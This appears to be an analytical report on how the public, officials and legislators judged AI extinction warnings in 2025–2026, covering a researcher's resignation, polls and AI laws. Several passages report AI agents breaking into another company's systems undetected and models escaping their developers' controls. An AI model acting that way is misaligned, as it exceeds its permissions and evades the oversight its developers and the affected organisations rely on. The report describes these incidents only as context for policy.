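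The record of failed predictions is a good argument against anyone who says that doom is certain. If five predicted apocalypses had each had a 90% chance of happening, humanity would have had a one in 100,000 chance of surviving them all. But if each had a 10% chance, humanity would have had a 59% chance of surviving all five, so we can infer very little from our survival about whether such warnings were reasonable. Most AI safety advocates who estimate the probability of disaster put it nearer to 10% than 90%, though some, such as Nate Soares, think disaster is the most likely outcome.

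The first of Palladium's examples also wasn't much of a false alarm. Writers in the 1920s and 1930s reasoned correctly that weapons would become more destructive, and some foresaw the bombing of cities. They overestimated what the bombing would achieve, and civilisation survived. In Williams's terms, they were right about the direction and wrong about the scale, but people in 1930 probably shouldn't have worried less about the next war.

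The Effective Altruism Forum post compared AI with other technology scares and found few good parallels. Victorian doctors wrongly feared that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, but they weren't predicting the end of the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly said it was safe. The author looked for the same kind of reassurance about AI and couldn't find it, which fits the survey of AI researchers that Scott Alexander cites.

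Warnings about the Year 2000 bug are harder to judge. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and programmers feared the programs would fail when 99 became 00. They spent more than a decade fixing the problem, governments spent billions, and Russia and the United States cooperated to keep their missile-warning systems working. The date passed quietly, and many people remember it as a panic. A disaster that people prevent looks like a false alarm, and by the sum above, the forecaster loses as much credibility for one as for the other. The programmers could at least point to the faulty code they had repaired. If governments slow AI down and nothing terrible happens in 2027, advocates will be able to point only to their account of what a model nobody built would have done.

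## Which messengers the public believed in September 2026

Almost nobody outside the industry had heard of Jacob Coxon when he warned about AI in September 2026, so he had no missed predictions to hurt his credibility. He was a 27-year-old British mathematician who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a former colleague considered him a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. A friend had once argued that pretraining could be dangerous for the world and urged him to stop, but he continued. The week after he resigned, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that his announcement had received more than 170 million views.

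### One resignation, two dates

Coxon announced his resignation on X on September 8. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints most of what he wrote. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and said that those building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

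The famous sentence was about what his colleagues believed. It gave no probability, and "could" allows for a small one. Having worked at two labs makes him a good witness to what people there say in private, but not an authority on whether they are right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, publicly agreed with him. In this reply he put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that this was the man responsible for the work describing its state, not a leak or a disgruntled exit.

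Coxon's date was about 2030 and Hubinger's was 2036, but some coverage merged them. A column in The Irish Times put the chance of humanity dying out before the next football World Cup, in 2030, at more than 10% and attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower". If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the decade, it would be only about 4% by 2030. In The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the AFP report correctly called the 10% Hubinger's own estimate, but the summary above it attributed the figure to Anthropic.

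Coxon soon added nearer dates himself, in interviews collected in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. But he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". Losing control in 2027 and dying by 2030 could be two steps in the same scenario, but critics could declare him wrong if either date passes without the predicted event.

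Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Donald Trump responded that the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering".

### Believing people who speak against their interest

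Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so listeners had an obvious reason to discount Huang's objection. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued against his own interest, for giving courts and prosecutors more power, than when he argued for giving them less.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined the reasoning behind this in 1978. They gave students a speech in which a politician sided with environmentalists against a company polluting a river. Some students learned that he had a pro-business background or audience, while others learned that his background or audience was environmentalist. The speech persuaded students more when they had expected him to side with the company.

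Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two reasons for distrusting a speaker. The speaker's background may distort what they believe (knowledge bias), or the speaker may know the truth but be unwilling to tell it to this audience (reporting bias). When someone says the opposite of what their background or audience would lead us to expect, we tend to conclude that the facts persuaded them.

Coxon did well on both counts. He had helped make AI more capable, so he seemed less likely than a lifelong campaigner to have started with the conclusion that it was dangerous. This was only partly true, because Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had impressed him at school. He was also leaving the industry, so he no longer had to please an employer. When he claimed that executives soften their words in public, he was accusing them of reporting bias.

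However, this effect depends on what the audience thinks the speaker's interest is. Hubinger criticised his employer's preparations shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public. That looks like a clear case of speaking against interest, but Axios reported that many people still took his warning for fear marketing. Anyone who thinks talk of danger helps sell AI would see him as helping the company, and might suspect Coxon of the same.

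A selection effect also weakens the evidence from Coxon's resignation. Suppose one lab employee in 50 would resign with a public warning if the danger were real, and one in 500 would do so if it were imaginary. If a randomly chosen employee resigned this way, the odds that the danger was real would rise tenfold. But we hear about Coxon because he resigned. Among 5,000 employees, about ten would do the same even if the danger were imaginary, so we should expect to hear from someone like him either way.

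The number of other insiders who agree matters more. Common Dreams quoted Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, as saying Coxon was right. It also quoted Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes. But they also chose to speak. The 2024 survey of AI researchers is better evidence of how common the fear is because it asked people who hadn't volunteered a warning.

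### Why earlier resignations had less effect

At least two people had left AI labs over such fears before Coxon, but they attracted far less attention. In 2024 William Saunders told a US Senate committee that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, writing that "the world is in peril" from AI and other risks and that he felt unable to act with sufficient integrity there.

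All three men gave up jobs at leading labs, so their willingness to speak against their own interest can't by itself explain the difference. Saunders and Sharma had worked on safety, and people might expect safety researchers to worry more than someone who trained the models. But many people who saw Coxon's post probably didn't know what pretraining was.

Saunders had also given a near date, telling the senators that AGI could arrive in as little as three years, so that doesn't explain the difference either. Coxon's post may have been easier to repeat because it combined a deadline, everyone's death and an accusation against two famous companies. Sharma's message was vaguer and wasn't only about AI.

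The rival explanation is that events in the summer of 2026 had made people more willing to believe such a warning. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and neither company noticed at first. At the end of July, more than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI also halted training of its latest models for two weeks. Saunders and Sharma had resigned before any of this happened.

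The focus groups run by Engagious support this explanation, since hearing about the break-in seemed to make catastrophe more plausible to people more than two weeks before Coxon resigned. But most of them hadn't known about it until then, so the incident alone had not alarmed the country. Joe Benton, who had been on the same British mathematical olympiad team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team in late August. His departure caused no comparable stir, though the summer's incidents had already happened. (His own warning, that "we may not survive this", came some time after he left.)

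The most likely explanation is that the incidents made Coxon's warning plausible, and people who had missed the incidents then learned about them through his resignation. He called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" in his original thread and talked about OpenAI's rogue agents in interviews. Luck probably mattered too, since a post can spread far more widely than an equally good one if a few prominent people happen to share it early. We can't say how much each of these contributed because there are only a handful of resignations to compare.

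### The claim that somebody organised it

Some supporters of faster AI development saw Coxon's resignation as part of a plot. They said people connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good, promoted it to win global regulations that would favour the biggest companies.

Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. They quickly helped publicize what he wrote, as did researchers at non-profits that had warned of catastrophe for years. Some of those non-profits' funders have links to effective altruism. Coxon also had social connections to the field through Newspeak House, a London residence for young people interested in technology and politics, where he had lived. Guests at its rooftop parties included Logan Graham, who now runs national-security testing at Anthropic.

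None of this shows that anyone recruited Coxon or told him what to believe. He wasn't prominent in the AI safety community before he resigned, and the friend who wanted him to give up pretraining had failed to persuade him. He also accused two of the biggest companies of acting irresponsibly, which would be odd if he were part of a plot to help them. A ban on improving models could protect the companies that are already ahead, so the accusation of a plot isn't absurd. But that is an objection to the ban, and it would apply equally if he had never asked anyone for advice.

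Experienced advocates helped with Coxon's post, so its 170 million views partly reflect their work. If a researcher acting alone had drawn that many, it might suggest that people will listen to any insider with a frightening story. The total would also include repeat views and views from people who thought the post was ridiculous.

An advocate in Coxon's position would be wise to disclose such help at the start. Part of his appeal was that he seemed to be an ordinary engineer speaking for himself, so an undisclosed network of supporters looks worse when discovered. Coxon has at least been open about his views since. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. But he told Hindustan Times that he is "definitely a doomer" if the word means someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing", a definition that doesn't include a date.

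### What the September polls asked

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. Common Dreams put the best-known result in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), that figure combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one.

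*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on September 30, found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Other polls found much lower figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported 27% before the summer's incidents, and *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reported 33% in October. The strongest answers to the four questions differ much less than the headlines suggest.

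| Poll | Subject of the question | Strong answers | Milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May 29–June 3, 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | 27% likely | – |
| Politico/Public First, September 13–15, 2,064 adults | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 37% almost certain or significant | 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, released September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 35% somewhat concerned |
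| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high | – |

Roughly a third of Americans seem seriously worried about extinction, and about another third will express some worry if a poll offers a mild answer. None of these questions gave a deadline. Someone who expects the danger in 2090 could have chosen the strongest answer, so the polls don't show whether people believed Coxon's date or Hubinger's.

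Support for a pause also depends on the options offered. Politico's poll found 48% in favour of pausing development of more advanced models and 31% in favour of continuing. Quinnipiac offered more choices, and the Arabic news site El Balad gives the full results in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Only 30% wanted to stop until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated, 47% wanted to slow down, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a similar result from YouGov's survey of 2,051 adults between September 16 and 18. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it.

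Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending September 20. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said a bad thing.

Much of the fear in these results predates Coxon. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* describes a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in which 61% thought AI could threaten the future of civilisation. That is close to Politico's 63% more than three years later, though the wording was different. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had also cooled earlier in 2026, especially among young adults.

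Answers changed little in polls that repeated a question. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August sample was about the same size as September's, the three-point rise could easily be chance.

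Coxon may have changed how much attention people paid to a fear they already had. In The Argument's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't put it in their top two. By September 20, 69% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. People can follow that news and still rank the cost of living above AI, so we would need to repeat The Argument's question to find out how much priorities changed.

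### Afraid of AI, wary of the people who build it

People can fear AI without trusting the executives who warn about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. In the same sample, 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have been both concerned and distrustful.

The leaders' support for a slowdown evidently didn't put most people off the idea. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all backed it, and far more Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that a slowdown would be good than said it would be bad. Perhaps people agreed with the proposal whatever they thought of the men making it. Some may have found it more convincing because it seemed to be against the companies' interest. None of the pollsters asked people for their reasons.

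Trump's reassurances don't seem to have convinced most people either. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about half of Republicans thought the pace was too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats.

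Republicans may have been more receptive to Trump's view that the warnings were a "hoax". In October, 24% of them told ABC's pollsters the risk of extinction was high, compared with 40% of Democrats. In Politico's September poll, 34% on the right and 43% on the left gave one of the two strongest answers. The gap was wider in October, but that may have nothing to do with Trump. The two polls asked different questions, and Politico's grouped people by how they had voted in 2024.

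No published poll from that autumn seems to have asked whether people trust AI safety advocates. The closest evidence is a year older and is about experts and researchers. In YouGov's late-2025 poll for Anthropic (2026), 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 20% trusted the federal government. AI companies came last with 15%.

Many advocates would call themselves independent experts, but we don't know whether respondents would call them that. A respondent might have pictured a professor of computer science, and might feel differently about a campaigner for a pause or an employee who has just left Anthropic. The question was also about who should make decisions. A person could believe Coxon's account of his colleagues and still not want him to decide how companies develop AI.

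Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 people whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The sources they trusted included university AI researchers, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody, and this rose to 26% among those who knew most about what AI can do. Those who knew least trusted company executives and engineers about as much as academic and non-profit researchers.

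AI researchers at non-profits are probably the closest match to advocates in any of these polls, but the description leaves out what makes advocates controversial. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey. If it had asked about "people who warn that AI could cause human extinction", it might have found more trust or much less. A pollster could settle this by showing random groups the same warning and attributing it to a campaigner, a professor, a current executive or a former employee. Half of each group could also see a near date, to show whether it reduces trust in some speakers more than others.

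### Advocates turn on Anthropic

Low public trust in AI companies gives advocates a reason to keep their distance. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause development on its own if it couldn't control the risks. Anthropic had argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry.

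The same centre had published the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. Executives' signatures were useful then because they showed that even the people building AI were worried. By 2026, an advocate who appeared alongside Amodei risked seeming to help market his company.

The new statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the safety movement is a front for Anthropic, since The Next Web reported that the statement came out just before the company sold shares to the public. But it doesn't show that the movement is independent of all companies, because Anthropic's rivals could benefit from the criticism. Many advocates also still work at Anthropic, including Hubinger, who thinks the company is trying its best.

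The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but the signers had very different views of AI. They included Max Tegmark, who has warned about losing control of AI since 2014, and Steven Pinker, who rejects the predictions of doom. Some were accelerationists, who might dislike Anthropic for wanting any regulation. Readers can't tell from a signature when the signer expects AGI, which was also true of the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The charge against Anthropic concerns a promise it dropped and what it is building now, and people can judge both without knowing when AGI will arrive.

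## How officials and legislators judge the advocates

The share of local elected officials in the United States who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in spring 2022 to 74% a year later. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures from surveys of 524 county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to the year 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%.

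So officials can change their minds quickly when AI seems to be speeding up. But the second survey was in May and June 2023, a few months after GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause, and around the time of the statement on extinction. We can't tell whether the officials were reacting to the technology, the advocates or the news. AI's reputation was also rising throughout, so we can't tell from the results whether support falls when forecasts seem to fail. Testing that would have required another survey in autumn 2025, after GPT-5.

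Fifty-two percent of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt informed enough. The rest of this evidence concerns Washington, where officials have more advisers but also have to decide whom to believe.

### What Congress and the security agencies expect

No one seems to have published a survey of members of Congress on when they expect AGI or what they think of the people who warn about it. The nearest substitute is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong. Its author had one language model search for every member's public statements on AI and another score how seriously each member took AGI. The post lists 21 members who took it seriously, about 4% of Congress: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members. The author spot-checked the scores and thought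 them reasonable but noisy, and a commenter who works in politics warned that members often vote differently from how they talk.

According to the list, seven of the 21 members, six of them Republicans, worry mainly or only about losing a race to China. They already accept that AGI is a serious prospect, and their focus on the race is the response Gary Marcus accuses advocates of encouraging. Better forecasts wouldn't persuade these seven to support a slowdown, because they disagree with the advocates about how to respond to AGI.

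Surveys of congressional staff cover narrower questions. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that only 37% wanted federal rules alone, which was Trump's approach. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, 11% thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework, while 43% thought it was likely to pass protections for children online.

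People who work on national security seem much readier to believe that AGI is near. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. Sixty-three percent of respondents expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032, and the median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the incident can't explain the answers.

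An advocate who told this group that AGI might arrive in 2031 would hardly seem like a crank. But the researchers recruited respondents through their own professional networks, and 85% of them already worked on AI's risks or opportunities. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, paid for the survey. Officials who think AI is overblown were probably less likely to spend up to 50 minutes answering it. Even these respondents worried most about hostile misuse, which 72% ranked among the top three threats from AI, while 39% ranked people gradually ceding control to AI in the top three.

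### Washington after GPT-5

Helen Toner reported that people in Washington saw GPT-5 as a disappointment and became more inclined to dismiss AI as hype. Two White House advisers said publicly that the predictions of imminent AGI had failed. Garrison Lovely warned in Obsolete that flawed reasoning about the launch was "having real consequences", and others feared that officials would stop preparing for AGI.

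The swing is clearer in officials' statements than in their actions. In January 2025 Trump signed an order removing barriers to AI development, and in July he published a plan to speed up AI adoption. That month his administration also told Nvidia that it could resume selling its H20 chips to China, which many advocates opposed. GPT-5 came out in August, so it can't have caused these decisions, but it gave the administration a new argument for them. We can't know whether a more impressive model would have changed the administration's policy.

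Politicians in California and New York kept working on catastrophic risk through the months when predictions of imminent AGI were least fashionable. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, on September 29, 2025, less than eight weeks after GPT-5's launch. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Legislators had started on both bills well before GPT-5, so momentum may explain why they became law. Still, both governors had a good opportunity to refuse, which suggests that a missed expectation was not enough to make them stop listening.

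Britain is a useful comparison because ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, lobbied there throughout the slump. It began with no parliamentary contacts and had about three people working on the UK Parliament. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), the House of Lords later held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026, MPs from several parties tabled a cybersecurity bill amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft. The debates might have happened without ControlAI, but British politicians were evidently still willing to meet people who talked about extinction.

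The British government also took superintelligence seriously without needing a date for its arrival. Asked about it in Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" but said the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government has not legislated, however. When the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence, also drafted by ControlAI, in September 2026, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* noted that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

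### What changed in September 2026

Members of Congress were anxious about AI months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House subcommittee's April roundtable on the technology, where the discussion turned to fears of destruction. The members' worries varied. One asked about AI-generated pornography that uses a real person's likeness, and another feared that a model with moral objections might stop American forces from using lethal force.

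The summer's incidents then led to bills in Congress. Days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders announced his own bill on September 3, five days before Coxon's post. His office justified it by citing OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems that had escaped controls or got into other organisations' computers. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, also connected the proposals in Congress to these incidents. Legislators had therefore started writing bills before Coxon's deadline brought the issue far more attention.

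Many politicians changed how they talked that month, but policy did not change. Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" but also called efforts to slow AI down an "impossible endeavor", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* that rushing to regulate in an emergency session would lose the race to China. The House then began a seven-week recess, and AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the new year, according to Understanding AI.

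On September 29, Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. He had suggested the new name a week earlier at the United Nations, where he also rejected international control of the technology. By "super intelligence" he meant AI in general, including the chatbots people already use. An official who talks about super intelligence in a meeting may therefore be following the order, and may have no opinion about AI that outperforms every human.

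Companies made voluntary pledges the same day. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- technical controls, including controls to stop its models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
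- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to supervise all of this and make sure that problems get fixed.

The first of these looks like a direct response to the summer's break-ins. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could both pass after very different audits. The agreement isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. The text allows that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law one day, while Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of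 regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published the details of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. A bipartisan alternative, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

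Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, wanted the government to act on AI faster than Congress could. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he called for immediate executive action, followed by legislation and perhaps a regulator like the old Atomic Energy Commission. He wanted to cut China off from American technology rather than halt American development, and he thought this would give Washington time to write careful rules.

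In August 2025, the administration's advisers dismissed the warnings on the grounds that AGI was not imminent. In September 2026, the president named the whole field super intelligence, said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and dismissed the warnings as a hoax. The administration had almost completely reversed its account of how powerful AI was, but it still opposed strict rules. Officials had a reason to oppose them in either case, because they saw no need to regulate weak AI and wanted to get powerful AI first. Their continued opposition is strong evidence that a slipped forecast was not the main reason advocates failed in Washington.

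The government's position did shift somewhat between the two moments, and AI models' concrete abilities seem to have influenced it more than forecasts did. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials an early look at powerful new models, though the final version cut the preview from 90 days to at most 30 (GigaLaw, *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*). The order condemns "overly burdensome regulation" and then cites new national security considerations. In October, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

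### Suspicion of whoever is paying

When the companies asked for regulation in September 2026, Vance said it felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) also quotes him accepting that AI has risks. Bannon disagreed with the White House about regulation but shared this suspicion, and thought new rules could give the biggest labs a "moat" against competitors. Neither man was objecting to predictions of when AGI would arrive, so even a perfect forecasting record wouldn't answer their concerns.

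Officials had heard similar suspicions about advocates for years. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was helping pay for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government. Critics told Politico that this network distracted officials from present harms and favoured licensing rules that would help leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

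Congress lacks technical staff, and a fellow who understands AI can be useful to an office whatever the funder believes. But if a foundation supports people who already worry about extinction, a senator should treat ten fellows who agree as little more evidence than one. The same caution applies to fellows funded by industry. Two months after its first story, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies were supporting a different group of AI fellows in Congress.

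The industry has since spent far more on elections. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started a super PAC called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million committed. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates.) It opposes what it calls a patchwork of state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

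These donors would have had less reason to spend $100 million on stopping the advocates if they had believed that GPT-5 had ended the advocates' influence. But they presumably planned the super PAC before the launch, and they also feared state laws unrelated to extinction. Still, their money gives legislators a reason to avoid the subject whether or not they find the warnings credible. A year later, Brockman signed the White House Accord, which mentions possibly making its commitments law. A company can consistently oppose 50 sets of state rules and accept one weak federal set, but this makes it hard for an official to guess what OpenAI would support in practice.

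### Laws that don't need an arrival date

Newsom had vetoed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He didn't argue that dangerous AI was far away. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also focuses on the largest models but mostly requires disclosure. Big developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must report serious safety incidents to the state.

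Neither SB 53 nor the European Union's AI Act assumes that AGI will arrive by any particular year. Sanders's bill doesn't either.

| Law or bill | AI it covers | Harm it addresses | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | $1 million per violation |
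| EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models, in force | General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 operations | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed | AI that exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, or could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Loss of human control | 20 years in prison, and loss of a company's charter |

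The two laws attach duties to models that companies can already build, so they don't depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A company that trains a model above the threshold has to look for certain dangers. Under California's law, an incident is catastrophic if it does enough damage and the model, for example, helped to make a biological weapon or evaded its developer's control. Many advocates fear evasion of control most, but a legislator can vote for this definition without believing predictions of extinction or AGI. The thresholds will go out of date as training methods change, so California requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold.

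Officials who expect advanced AI soon don't always push for stricter law, either. In May 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, not around 2050, as officials had once thought. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, though those rules are separate from the ones for the most capable models.

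Timing matters much more for Sanders's bill, because it combines a ban with a pause. If superintelligence is 50 years away, the permanent ban would impose almost no burden for decades, since nobody could build it anyway. The pause would impose a burden from the first day, so a senator who expects AGI in 2070 could reasonably vote for the ban and against the pause. To win that senator's support for the pause, an advocate would have to argue that the danger might come soon, or that today's models are already dangerous enough to justify it.
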